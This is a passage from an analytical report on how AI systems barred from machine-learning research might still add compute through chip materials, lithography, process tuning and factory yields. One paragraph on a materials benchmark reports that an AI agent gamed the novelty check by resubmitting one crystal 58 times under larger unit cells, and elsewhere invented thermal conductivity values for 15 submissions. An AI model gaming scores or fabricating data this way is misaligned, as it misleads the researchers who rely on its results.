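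Model developers can also adapt their models to the hardware. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B uses matrices with a dimension of 64, a common choice for GPUs. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* explains that recent TPUs work best with multiples of 256, so the model runs less efficiently on them. A developer who planned to use TPUs would choose different dimensions. When someone in Dally's audience suggested that GPUs already limit which algorithms researchers invent, he called this "a very good thing". If a restricted system designed a cheap and fast matrix multiplier, AI companies would have a strong reason to design their next models for it.

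## AI materials discovery for transistors and wiring

In Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's gains, better materials count as manufacturing improvements, which don't depend on the workload. A machine learning exclusion would therefore barely restrict the search for them. AI systems have proposed millions of new crystals, but people have found the leading candidates for transistors and wiring without AI, and no production chip appears to contain a material that AI discovered.

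### Why thin wires conduct badly

Halving the width of a square wire quarters its cross-section and so quadruples its resistance. Below a width of about 40 nanometres, the resistance of copper wire rises even faster. An electron in copper travels about 39 nanometres on average before something deflects it, a distance called the mean free path. In a narrower wire, electrons often hit the surfaces and the boundaries between the small crystals, or grains, that make up the metal. These collisions raise the metal's resistivity, which is its resistance after allowing for the wire's shape. Signals then travel more slowly, and more of the supply voltage is lost before it reaches the transistors.

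Engineers usually combine two models, which *Epitaxial metals for interconnects beyond Cu* (2020) introduces: Fuchs–Sondheimer for surfaces and Mayadas–Shatzkes for grain boundaries. For a square wire, they give approximately:

ρ = ρ₀ × [1 + 3/4 × (1 − p) × λ/w + 3/2 × R/(1 − R) × λ/g]

Here ρ₀ is the resistivity of a thick piece of the metal, λ is the mean free path, w is the wire's width and g is the size of its grains. p is the share of electrons hitting a surface that bounce off without losing forward motion, and R is the share of electrons hitting a grain boundary that bounce back.

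If every surface collision is random (p = 0), grain boundaries reflect a third of the electrons, and the grains are as wide as the wire, the formula becomes ρ₀ × (1 + 1.5 λ/w). Resistivity then rises from 1.7 microohm-centimetres in thick copper to 4.2 in a wire 40 nanometres wide and 11.6 in one 10 nanometres wide. Shrinking the wire from 40 to 10 nanometres therefore raises its resistance 44-fold, compared with 16-fold from the smaller cross-section alone.

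Ruthenium is a much worse conductor than copper in bulk, with a resistivity of about 7.6 microohm-centimetres, but its electron mean free path is only about 6.7 nanometres, according to *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026). Ruthenium also may not need the barrier that manufacturers put around copper wires to stop copper atoms from drifting into the surrounding insulation. The barrier carries almost no current, and if it is 2 nanometres thick on every side, a 10-nanometre wire has a copper core only 6 nanometres wide.

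| Square wire, 1 micrometre long | 40 nm wide | 10 nm wide |
|---|---|---|
| Copper, no barrier | 26 Ω | 1,160 Ω |
| Copper, 2 nm barrier | 34 Ω | 5,080 Ω |
| Ruthenium, no barrier | 59 Ω | 1,520 Ω |

Copper is the better choice at 40 nanometres and ruthenium at 10. Real wires differ in p, R and grain size, so the exact crossover depends on how the factory makes them. The models also become less reliable in very thin metal. *Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026) points out that the models leave out changes in the metal's electronic structure, including surface states that can carry current.

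### Why thin transistors leak

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel underneath, allowing current to flow. An insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. The gate's control over the channel is proportional to κ/t, where t is the layer's thickness and κ (the dielectric constant) measures how strongly the insulator responds to an electric field. For decades, the insulator was silicon dioxide, and manufacturers improved control by thinning it. At around one nanometre, however, electrons tunnel through the layer, and the chip wastes power even when idle.

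A thicker layer with a higher κ controls the channel equally well with less tunnelling. Silicon dioxide has a κ of 3.9 and hafnium oxide about 20, so 3 nanometres of hafnium oxide controls the channel as well as about 0.6 nanometres of silicon dioxide (3 × 3.9/20). Intel began using hafnium-based insulators in production in 2007, after years of conventional materials research. The insulation between wires needs a low κ instead, because a higher κ makes neighbouring wires store more charge, which every signal has to move.

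A very short transistor also leaks current through its channel when switched off, unless the channel is thin. But a silicon channel only a few nanometres thick conducts poorly because electrons scatter off its uneven surfaces. Two-dimensional materials such as molybdenum disulfide form naturally smooth layers three atoms thick. Physicists had built transistors from single layers by 2011, again without AI. It is still difficult to grow large sheets with few defects and to connect them to metal.

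### Conductors that physicists found first

Researchers singled out ruthenium and molybdenum, both ordinary elements, by measuring thin films and calculating mean free paths. *Finite Size Effects in Highly Scaled Ruthenium Interconnects* (2017), for instance, modelled ruthenium wires with cross-sections of 30 to 130 square nanometres and found that grain boundaries caused most of the extra resistance.

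Topological semimetals can have a lower resistivity in thinner pieces, because electrons in their conducting surface states are hard to scatter backwards and a thinner piece has more surface for its volume. Han, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Topological Metal MoP Nanowire for Interconnect*, found that molybdenum phosphide nanowires matched copper interconnects once their cross-section fell below 500 square nanometres, about 22 nanometres on a side.

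*Surface conduction and reduced electrical resistivity in ultrathin noncrystalline NbP semimetal* (Khan, Ramdas and colleagues, 2024) reports that niobium phosphide conducts better in very thin films than in thicker ones. A film 1.5 nanometres thick had a resistivity of 34 microohm-centimetres, compared with about 100 for ordinary metals of similar thickness and about 200 for niobium phosphide 80 nanometres thick. The films were deposited at 400 °C and did not need to be perfect crystals. This matters because wiring is added after the transistors, and a chip at that stage can't survive the temperatures at which perfect crystals usually grow.

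However, each film sat on a 4-nanometre layer of niobium, and the figure of 34 comes from subtracting that layer's contribution. The niobium and the phosphide together measured 51, and a thinner niobium layer gave worse results. Films are also easier to make than narrow wires, whose extra surfaces and rough edges could reduce the advantage.

### From a proposed crystal to a working part

AI could speed up the search for materials like these. A typical search runs as follows:

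1. Software proposes crystals, either by swapping elements in known ones or by generating new arrangements of atoms.
2. A learned potential, a neural network trained on earlier quantum calculations, estimates each crystal's energy in a fraction of a second.
3. The best candidates go through density functional theory (DFT), a much slower quantum calculation of how their electrons behave.
4. Chemists or robots try to make the survivors.
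5. X-ray diffraction shows whether the atoms sit where the prediction put them, and other instruments measure properties such as resistivity.
6. Engineers build the material into a test device, and if it works they spend years fitting it into a factory's process.

The proposing and calculating involve elements, positions and energies, and nothing about how AI systems learn.

Most searches judge stability by the convex hull, which marks the lowest energy any mixture of known materials can reach at each composition. Suppose elements A and B each have zero energy and the compound AB has an energy of −0.60 electronvolts per atom. A mixture of A and AB with three atoms of A for every atom of B then has an energy of −0.30 electronvolts per atom. A proposed compound A₃B with an energy of −0.35 is stable by that measure. If its energy were −0.25, it would lie 50 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom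 above the hull and would tend to separate into A and AB.

The calculation usually assumes absolute zero and gives every atom a fixed place. In a furnace, two similar elements may share the same sites at random. At 1,000 °C, random mixing in equal parts lowers the free energy by about 76 meV per shared site, so the ordered crystal is more stable only if ordering lowers the energy by more than that. A database can therefore list an ordered crystal as new when chemists can make only a disordered mixture, often one already in the literature. Most of the disputes over AI materials discovery involve this problem.

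### Millions of predictions and few confirmed discoveries

GNoME, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023, represents a crystal as a graph of atoms, much as AlphaChip represents a circuit as a graph of components, and predicts the crystal's energy. The project reported 2.2 million crystals that were stable relative to the materials in earlier databases. About 380,000 remained stable when the new crystals were also compared with one another.

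The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri doubted that many of Google DeepMind's predicted crystals were useful discoveries. According to *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026), they argued that many were trivial variants of known compounds or combined too many elements to be plausible. Google DeepMind's best answer is that other laboratories had independently made hundreds of the crystals. That supports the stability predictions, but hundreds is a tiny fraction of the total. *From prediction to realization* describes the same gap for the whole field, with millions of AI-predicted structures and only several hundred made. These syntheses also don't show whether the crystals conduct or insulate well.

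Microsoft's MatterGen starts with a random arrangement of atoms and removes the randomness step by step, as image generators do. Users can steer it towards a chosen property. Microsoft reported in 2025 that MatterGen's crystals were more than twice as likely to be new and stable as those from earlier generative models. As a demonstration, the team looked for a crystal that resists compression and made one of the results, a tantalum chromium oxide (TaCr₂O₆).

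The atoms in the sample turned out to be disordered. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that the sample was essentially TaCrO₄, which chemists reported in 1971. That compound was in the data Microsoft used to check for novelty, and the training data contained several ordered versions of it. Juelsholt also reanalysed the published X-ray data. Microsoft's fit had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is impossible. With realistic vibrations, tantalum made up about 43 per cent of the metal atoms, closer to the half in the 1971 compound than to the third that MatterGen had predicted. The older compound also resists compression slightly better.

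MatterGen's developers had acknowledged the difficulty with disorder and described their sample as a disordered version of the predicted material. Nobody had previously reported the predicted ratio of tantalum to chromium, but chemists already knew that the two metals mix in this structure over a wide range of ratios, so one more ratio is weak evidence that MatterGen can find new materials.

### The A-Lab and its correction

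The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes and measures powders automatically. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it targets that calculations from Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database, placed on or near the hull. One model suggested ingredients by comparing each target with compounds in the literature, and another chose the heating temperature. Robots mixed and heated the powders and took X-ray measurements, which software interpreted.

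When a recipe failed, the A-Lab identified which ingredients had reacted with each other and looked for a route that avoided intermediates with little energy left to drive the final reaction. For one calcium iron phosphate, the original route formed intermediates that would release only 8 meV per atom on turning into the target. A different route raised this to 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent. In the corrected account, the A-Lab made 36 of 57 targets in 17 days, though only 30 per cent of its 353 recipes worked.

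The original version claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the X-ray data and concluded that none was new. They thought two-thirds were probably known disordered versions of the ordered crystals the database had predicted. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds explained the data better. They blamed the automated analysis, which looked for signs of the target and did not properly test other explanations.

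In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues conceded that their claims of novelty could be misinterpreted. They said they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They also reanalysed the data by hand, confirming 36 of the 40 remaining successes and classing the other four as inconclusive. The reanalysis, which reviewers assessed, supports the claim that the A-Lab often made its targets, if partly disordered versions count, but not the claim that the lab discovered new compounds.

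Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so, and counted a success only if the predicted ordered crystal formed and nobody had reported the compound before. The three successes were GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Ten other compounds formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal, and 11 separated into several materials.

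These predictions came from databases, not a generative AI model, but generative models learn from the same databases. The team tried only one synthesis method, so some of the compounds it failed to make may form under other conditions. Results also depend heavily on the choice of targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15.

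Part of the problem looks fixable. A separate model that predicts disorder from the chemical formula alone estimated a probability of disorder of 20 per cent or less for the three new compounds, and above 50 per cent for nine of the ten targets that came out disordered. Running this check before synthesis would waste much less laboratory time.

No one knows how much AI increases the output of materials researchers. A 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials with AI. MIT disowned the paper in 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data, so the paper is no longer credible evidence.

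Novelty matters less for chips than for these disputes. Ruthenium and hafnium oxide were both familiar long before anyone considered them for chips. An AI system that identified a useful property in an old compound would help the hardware route as much as one that generated a new compound. But identifying such a property would require predicting how the material behaves in a layer a few nanometres thick, which stability calculations do not show.

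### Searches for better wires

Several recent studies search for wiring materials, mostly with quantum calculations rather than AI. They usually rank candidates by ρ₀ × λ, because that product appears in the terms of the wire formula that grow as the wire narrows. They also calculate how tightly a material's atoms are bound, because tightly bound atoms are less likely to drift under a current and the material is less likely to need a barrier. *Exploring binary intermetallics for advanced interconnect applications using ab initio simulations* (2025) applies this approach to compounds of two metals.

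The 2026 study of ruthenium compounds shortlisted 61 of 2,106. *Cobalt Binary Compounds for Advanced Interconnect Materials* (Maeng, 2026) picked 13 of 143 cobalt compounds, but only six beat copper on the calculated measures. Maeng kept the other seven because they might be more reliable or easier to build into a chip. Neither study shows that its candidates work as wires.

In *Accelerated Discovery of Topological Conductors for Nanoscale Interconnects*, Tyner, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used physics simulations to find candidate wiring materials, then machine learning to widen the search. They simulated nanowires of topological materials with different surfaces and current directions, and calculated how much current the surfaces alone would carry. Titanium sulfide, zirconium diboride and three metal nitrides did as well as copper or better. The team then trained a random forest, a fairly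 simple machine learning model, on the results to predict surface conduction in other compounds.

These candidates are worse than copper by the usual measure, ρ₀ × λ, which is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ ohm square metres for copper, 11 to 12 × 10⁻¹⁶ for zirconium diboride and 37 to 41 × 10⁻¹⁶ for titanium sulfide. The case for them depends on the surface current, which Tyner and colleagues calculated at absolute zero. They expect the ranking to hold at room temperature because atomic vibrations should disturb surface electrons only weakly. They knew of no report that anyone had made titanium sulfide in this form.

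### Searches for better insulators

Generative models have made more early progress on insulators. *Enhancing Materials Discovery with Valence Constrained Design in Generative Modeling* (2025) describes a generative model steered towards crystals with a high dielectric constant (κ). The model that guided it, trained on just 944 examples, predicted a κ of 62 for one of the crystals, and a quantum calculation gave about 70 along one direction. Both figures are theoretical. A good gate insulator also has to block current and form a clean boundary with the channel.

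Data are even scarcer for the highest κ values. *Expanding the extreme-k dielectric materials space through physics-validated generative reasoning* (2026) counts only 14 known compounds in the Materials Project with a κ above about 150 and uses a language model to suggest more. Much of its motivation comes from capacitors, which also need a high κ, so its results may help electronics without improving transistors.

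Screening can greatly reduce the number of candidates. Kilic, Wines and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate nearly 100,000 possible semiconductors. Six that were missing from existing datasets were near the hull, according to quantum calculations, and only one of them, Na₃S₂, was dynamically stable, meaning small vibrations would not shift it into a different structure.

*Material Discovery Bench*, from the San Francisco start-up Discovered Materials, gives general AI agents the harder task of finding insulators to go between stacked layers of memory and logic. Stacking shortens the distance data travel, but it traps heat, so the insulator has to conduct heat well and still have a dielectric constant (κ) below 10. The company says stacking could cut the energy of moving each bit by a factor of 10 to 100. The gain in FLOP per joule would be smaller, because moving data uses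 only part of a chip's energy. If that part were 60 per cent, a tenfold cut would raise FLOP per joule about 2.2-fold, and a hundredfold cut about 2.5-fold.

Seven models proposed more than 500 materials that met the targets in simulation. Each proposal also had to include a recipe for making the material as a thin film. An AI grader, using criteria written by film deposition experts, judged only one of these recipes plausible. It came from GPT-5.6 Sol, but 81 per cent of even that model's recipes had critical flaws. The company is trying to make the material.

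The agents also exploited the scoring. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with ever larger repeating units, which the novelty check treated as different crystals. Juelsholt thinks MatterGen's novelty check has a similar weakness and fails to recognise one structure described in two ways. In another run, Fable 5 made up thermal conductivities for 15 submissions in a row. The benchmark recalculates these values, but a search without this check would fill its shortlist with false leads.

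### Companies and production chips

Investors and governments are nevertheless paying for more of this work. Periodic Labs, whose co-founder Ekin Dogus Cubuk helped create GNoME at Google DeepMind, wants to find superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Superconductors carry current without producing heat, but existing ones need extreme cold (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* reports that the company is also working with a chipmaker on heat dissipation. Its AI agents help the chipmaker's engineers interpret experiments, which could improve a chip without any new material. Periodic Labs has apparently not published a new material for chips.

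Radical AI's chief scientist is Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders. The company's automated laboratory can make and test more than 25 alloys a day, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). That speed addresses the shortage of experimental data, although a bulk alloy is very different from a film a few atoms thick inside a chip.

In July 2026 the US Department of Commerce agreed to give the start-up SandboxAQ $500 million for AI-led work on semiconductor materials. Evertiq's *SandboxAQ wins $500M award to accelerate AI-led materials discovery* (2026) lists the goals as replacements for PFAS (long-lasting fluorine chemicals used in chip making), better catalysts, magnets without rare earths, and batteries for backup power in chip factories. Success would mainly make the chip supply cleaner and more secure. It would do little to make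 each chip faster or more efficient, though a factory that avoids a shortage produces more chips.

No company appears to have announced a production chip that contains an AI-discovered material. Chipmakers keep many of their recipes secret, so one could already be in use, but the firms working on this describe it as still to come. When Discovered Materials announced its first funding in August 2026, co-founder Advaith Sridhar hoped to have a useful material within a year. In a later interview with Fernholz, in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems*, Sridhar was more confident and expected one sooner. The company had also given leading AI models several days on each of five open materials science problems, and the models made little headway.

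## Lithography, process development and the delay before new chips run

The second premise holds only if a chip improvement found by a restricted system becomes running compute soon enough to matter. A factory can adopt better inspection software within months. A new chip design takes about a year to go from tape-out to customers, a new factory takes three or four years to build, and the latest kind of lithography took more than three decades to develop. AI and faster computers have sped up some chip-making calculations, but much of the delay is physical.

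### Printing with blurred light

Lithography machines print features smaller than the wavelength of the light they use. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology*, explain the limit with the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ depends on the mask, the light source and the light-sensitive film. ASML's 2004 machine used 193-nanometre light with a numerical aperture of 1.35 and could print features as small as 38 nanometres, which implies a k₁ of 0.27. Its 2013 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine used 13.5-nanometre light with a numerical aperture of 0.33 and could print 13-nanometre features, which implies a k₁ of 0.32. Shortening the wavelength or widening the aperture requires a new machine, but computational lithography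 lowers k₁ on existing machines, mostly by changing the mask.

The mask has to differ from the intended pattern because light spreads on its way to the wafer. Suppose a wafer is a row of cells, and each cell receives half the light aimed at it and a quarter of the light aimed at each neighbour. A cell prints if it receives at least 0.8 units. If the opening in the mask is exactly as long as a three-cell wire, the middle cell receives 1 unit and the end cells receive 0.75, so only the middle one prints. If the opening is one cell longer at each end, the wire's three cells each receive 1 unit and the two extra cells receive 0.75, so the wire prints correctly.

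If a second wire is in line with the first, with a gap of two cells, lengthening both openings by a full cell would fill the gap and join the wires. The inner ends can extend by only 0.2 to 0.73 of a cell. With an extension of 0.3, the inner end of each wire receives 0.825 units and prints, while the cells in the gap receive 0.475 and stay clear. The right correction for each shape therefore depends on its neighbours, and a modern chip layout has trillions of shapes.

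Real light also behaves as a wave. Yang (2026), in *Pushing the Limits of Inverse Lithography with Generative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a standard simplified model of the image on the wafer:

I = Σ αᵢ |M ⊗ hᵢ|²

M is the mask, each hᵢ is one of the blurs the optics produce, ⊗ means applying that blur, and αᵢ is its weight. The film prints wherever the brightness I exceeds a threshold. Calculating the printed pattern from a mask is straightforward, but no formula gives the mask for a wanted pattern. The blur destroys fine detail and the threshold discards the exact brightness, so many masks can print the same pattern and some patterns have no mask that prints them perfectly. Software has to search for a mask, and it can get stuck on one that no small change improves even though a much better one exists.

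Engineers originally looked up corrections in tables of rules. From 2001 they used optical proximity correction, in which software simulates the print and moves the edges of the mask's shapes to reduce the errors. Inverse lithography goes further by treating every pixel of the mask as adjustable. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had already done this in 1981 by flipping pixels at random and keeping the flips that improved the image. The method gives better masks but takes so much computation that chipmakers have mostly used it on trouble spots, and *MorphOPC* (2026) still describes the computation as prohibitive for a full chip.

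### What faster computers and AI have added

A typical set of masks can take more than 30 million hours of processor time, according to eeNews Europe, or about 3,400 years on one processor. Nvidia's cuLitho software moves this work to GPUs. Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, tested it on layouts from IMEC, a Belgian research institute. Their correction software works in rounds:

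1. It simulates what the current mask would print.
2. It measures how far each printed edge is from its intended position.
3. It proposes new positions for segments of the mask's edges.
4. It rejects moves that would make the mask impossible to manufacture, then starts the next round.

Simulation takes about half the running time on ordinary processors, so by Amdahl's law even instant simulation would only double the overall speed. Nvidia therefore rewrote the geometry and rule checks for GPUs as well, and the whole process became 34 times as fast. A neural network then supplied better starting masks, which halved the number of rounds and sped up the process by a further factor of 1.7. Together, these changes made the process 57 times as fast, not counting the time to train the network.

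Most of the speedup came from running ordinary optics and geometry calculations on GPUs, which a system under a machine learning exclusion could work on. The system would not be allowed to design the neural network, but people could add it.

IMEC also printed the patterns on wafers. With the cuLitho masks, the depth of focus, which is how far the wafer can be from perfect focus before the print fails, rose from 59 to 80 nanometres. Average errors in feature width fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nanometres across the range of focus. The two sets of masks weren't fully comparable, because only the cuLitho masks had corrections for poor focus. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues thought those corrections required too much computation for ordinary processors, so the improvement shows what a factory can do with spare computing power. At perfect focus, the two sets printed about equally well.

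Yang, also at Nvidia, trained a network to propose several masks for each design. The software quickly refines them all and keeps the best. Training rewarded the network more when its masks had smaller edge errors after refinement, so it learned to propose good starting points instead of copying imperfect examples. On an academic benchmark, the method roughly doubled the number of masks the software could process in a given time.

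The reported gains in production are smaller. In 2024 Nvidia announced that TSMC was moving cuLitho into production, after joint tests in which the software processed curved masks 45 times as fast. In June 2026 Nvidia (2026) put TSMC's gain at 20 to 50 per cent in "cost effectiveness or cycle time". The two claims use different measures. GPU servers also cost far more than ordinary ones, so costs fall less than computing time. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate that a 57-fold speedup cuts the cost of each layer by a factor of only 5.7.

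Nvidia says cuLitho can process a mask overnight that used to take two weeks. If that brought a whole chip forward by two weeks, buyers would get about 1.6 per cent more compute per dollar during those two weeks, at the usual pace of hardware progress. A chipmaker could instead use the saved time to make better masks, which might be worth more if they raise the yield.

### Engineers against algorithms

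After lithography, a factory has to etch the pattern into the wafer, and process engineers spend months looking for settings that work. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, turned this search into a game in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023). Players chose 11 settings, such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature, to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. A simulator returned six measurements of the hole and a picture of its cross-section.

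Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and its measurements, and running the machine cost another $1,000 per batch of recipes. Whoever met every target for the least money won. A random recipe had a 0.003 per cent chance of success.

Six engineers with doctorates took part. The three senior engineers spent about half as much as the three junior ones to make the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. The engineers progressed quickly at first, then struggled to get all six measurements right at once.

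The engineers competed against three versions of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. The algorithms started with 32 random recipes and no information about etching. Only 13 of 300 runs beat the best engineer. The researchers stopped most of the others at $105,000, but let one continue until it succeeded, at a cost of $739,000.

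Kanarik and colleagues then gave the algorithms the best engineer's early results and a narrower range of settings to search. The best algorithm reached the target for a median of $52,000, including the engineer's share of the cost. If the engineer handed over too early, the algorithm had too little data, but waiting too long added the cost of experiments that didn't help much. People were better than the algorithms at finding the right region but worse at making the final adjustments.

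The rules may have exaggerated the algorithms' weakness. The algorithms submitted one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each, while the engineers averaged four to a batch, or $1,250 each. The algorithms also did not use the pictures. But the narrower range helped them a lot, because it made a random recipe about 90 times as likely to succeed. The game was also a simulation, and real machines drift and vary.

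The most important result for the hardware route is that the algorithms failed because they lacked knowledge of etching. A system trained on physics and chemistry might supply the early judgement that the engineers provided, and a machine learning exclusion would not remove that knowledge. Kanarik and colleagues did not test such a system. Such a system would still need experiments near the target, where small interactions between settings matter and general knowledge helps little.

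Later work has used real equipment. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, published in August 2026, describes an algorithm that tuned the growth of gallium oxide, a semiconductor used mainly in power electronics. The researchers worked out rules from its experiments, and a person who followed these rules, changing one setting at a time, nearly matched the algorithm's best film after 58 runs. This reversed the handover in the etching game, since the person learned from the algorithm's experiments.

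### More working chips from the same factory

Improving yield is one of the fastest ways to get more compute, because the factory and the chip design already exist. If 60 per cent of the chips on each wafer work and better process control raises that to 66 per cent, the factory produces 10 per cent more working chips from the same wafers.

TSMC already uses machine learning for this. Nvidia's June 2026 announcement describes GPU-powered scheduling of the factory's machines, image-recognition models that look for nanometre-scale defects, and models that draw on hundreds of thousands of process measurements to reduce variation between wafers. It reports "significant" or "notable" improvements from the process control and scheduling but gives no figures for either. Chipmakers closely guard their yields, so outsiders can't tell how much AI has raised them.

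Other researchers use neural networks to predict the shape an etching recipe will produce. *EPreNet*, a 2026 example, cites an earlier network that predicted errors in the width of etched patterns, on average to within 15 per cent of the errors' true size. Predictions this accurate could help engineers rule out bad recipes, but could not replace measurements on a wafer.

### From the laboratory to volume production

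The history of EUV shows how long a new manufacturing technology can take to develop. Hiroo Kinoshita, at the Japanese company NTT, reported the first images made with EUV light in 1986. An Intel-led consortium began paying for research at American national laboratories in 1997, and ASML delivered two research machines in 2006. Even after the 2013 machine, Samsung did not begin volume production until 2018, and TSMC did not until 2019. The light source caused much of the delay. ASML makes EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and it did not demonstrate the 250 watts needed for fast production until 2017.

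The high-κ gate insulator took about a decade to get from research to production. Researchers were testing hafnium compounds by the late 1990s. These insulators worked badly with the silicon gates of the time, so engineers had to find suitable metals for the gate as well. Intel announced a working combination in 2003 and put it into production in 2007. TSMC followed in 2011, so many chip designers who depended on it waited another four years.

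A new chip on an existing process takes much less time. OpenAI's Jalapeño reached tape-out in November 2025, and the company plans to deploy it by the end of 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that the chips for its Rubin platform had taped out, and in June 2026 the company announced that production shipments would begin that autumn. Both examples suggest a wait of about a year after tape-out, of which making the chips takes four to six months. Engineers also need time to test the first samples and prepare the complete system, and a serious bug can mean new masks and another round of wafers.

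New factories take even longer. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took a little under three years, from April 2022 to December 2024. Intel broke ground in Ohio in 2022, but in 2025 it postponed completion of the first factory there to 2030, partly to match its spending to demand.

The waits in this table are rough:

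| Improvement | What has to change | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Better scheduling, inspection or process control | Software and settings in an existing factory | Months |
| New chip on an existing process | Masks and packaging | About a year from tape-out |
| New manufacturing process | Recipes, some machines and the chip designs | Several years |
| More production capacity | A building and a full set of machines | Three to four years from ground-breaking |
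| New lithography or transistor material | Often all of the above | Ten years or more |

TSMC announced its new A14 process in April 2025 and planned to start production in 2028. *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reports that A14 is progressing faster than TSMC's N2 process did at the same stage, but that doesn't establish that AI is the reason.

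### How quickly a better chip changes the fleet

Older chips keep running after a better one goes on sale. Suppose the world's AI chips provide 1 unit of compute, and the total doubles every year as companies buy more. A new chip then arrives that does 20 per cent more work. Buyers choose it for every new machine and buy the same number of chips as they would have without it.

In the first year, the new chip adds 1.2 units instead of the 1 the old chip would have added, so the total is 2.2 units instead of 2. In the second year, it adds 2.4 units instead of 2.

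| Years after the first shipments | Total with the old chip | Total with the new chip | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.6 | 15% |
| 3 | 8 | 9.4 | 17.5% |

The gain in the fleet's total compute n years after shipments begin is 20% × (1 − ½ⁿ), which approaches 20 per cent as the older chips become a smaller share of the total. If shipments begin a year after tape-out, the gain is zero one year after tape-out and 10 per cent after two. In a fleet that doubles yearly, 15 per cent more compute is equivalent to being about ten weeks ahead.

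A large developer, however, gets the full 20 per cent as soon as it opens a new data centre filled entirely with the new chip. The most demanding training runs usually take place on the newest machines, so the added compute can reach the most capable AI systems well before it makes much difference to the world total.

### When memory or packaging sets the limit

The example assumes that buyers can get as many new chips as they want. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and advanced packaging to join the two. Both were in short supply going into 2026. SK Hynix, a leading HBM maker, said in October 2025 that customers had already reserved all the memory it would make in 2026. Micron, a rival, said in December that it could supply only half to two-thirds of what several key customers wanted. In October, TSMC had also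 described its packaging capacity as very tight.

Such a shortage can cancel an improvement in the processor. Suppose the new chip does 20 per cent more work but needs 20 per cent more memory. If the supply of memory is fixed, manufacturers can make only five-sixths as many accelerators, which together do the same amount of work as before (5/6 × 1.2 = 1). The fleet in the example would still grow to 2 units after a year, as it would have without the new chip. The same happens if the new chip's package takes up 20 per cent more of the limited packaging capacity.

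Memory shortages also limit the benefit of higher yields. A factory that produces 10 per cent more working processors adds no compute if there is no memory for the extra ones. Those processors cannot be used until memory production catches up, and new memory factories take years to build.

The shortage doesn't cancel every gain. If a new chip does 20 per cent more work with the same memory and the same size of package, manufacturers can make as many as before, and total computing capacity rises by the full 20 per cent. But a faster processor makes little difference to work limited by memory bandwidth, such as generating answers for only a few users at a time.

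During a shortage, the most valuable invention might be a way to get more out of each memory stack. A restricted system that improved memory yields or packaging could add more compute than one that designed a better processor. In data centres short of electricity, lower energy use might matter more than either.

### Whether AI would shorten the wait

If AI can design better chips, it might also get them into production faster. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that it takes months to bring a new chip technology into existing factories, many more months to make a useful stock of chips, and years to build new factories. It adds that all these delays might shrink as AI speeds up technological progress, since people who wanted chips sooner would look for faster ways to build factories.

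TSMC is already trying to shorten the design stage. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit*, reports that the company is preparing AI agents with knowledge of its manufacturing processes and promises that they will speed up chip development. If such agents find more mistakes before tape-out, they could save months by avoiding a second set of masks. Nvidia says that TSMC's chemistry simulations for materials run 50 times faster on average on GPUs, which lets engineers reject more ideas before testing them on a wafer.

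Amdahl's law limits these savings too. Suppose a 12-month wait consists of six months of analysis and decisions and six months of physical work. If AI made the analysis and decisions ten times as fast, the wait would fall to 6.6 months, and speeding them up further could never bring it below six. Better scheduling could shorten the physical half, because wafers spend much of their time waiting for machines. Factories already rush urgent wafers through, but this delays the others, so it helps a few important chips more than total output.

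AI might save more time on long research projects than on a year-long production cycle. Much of the decade behind the high-κ insulator went into finding a combination of materials that worked, and a good guide to the physics could have avoided some of the failures. Kanarik and colleagues' result also supports this, since the combined approach halved the cost of reaching the target. But even if AI halved the length of a ten-year project, it would still take five years. The main obstacle to EUV was getting a machine to produce more light, which required building and testing one version after another.

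No one has yet published an example of AI taking years off the development of a manufacturing process. Until someone does, the case for quick gains depends mostly on higher yields and on new chips made with existing processes, where the wait is already short.

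## Energy and cooling as a source of compute

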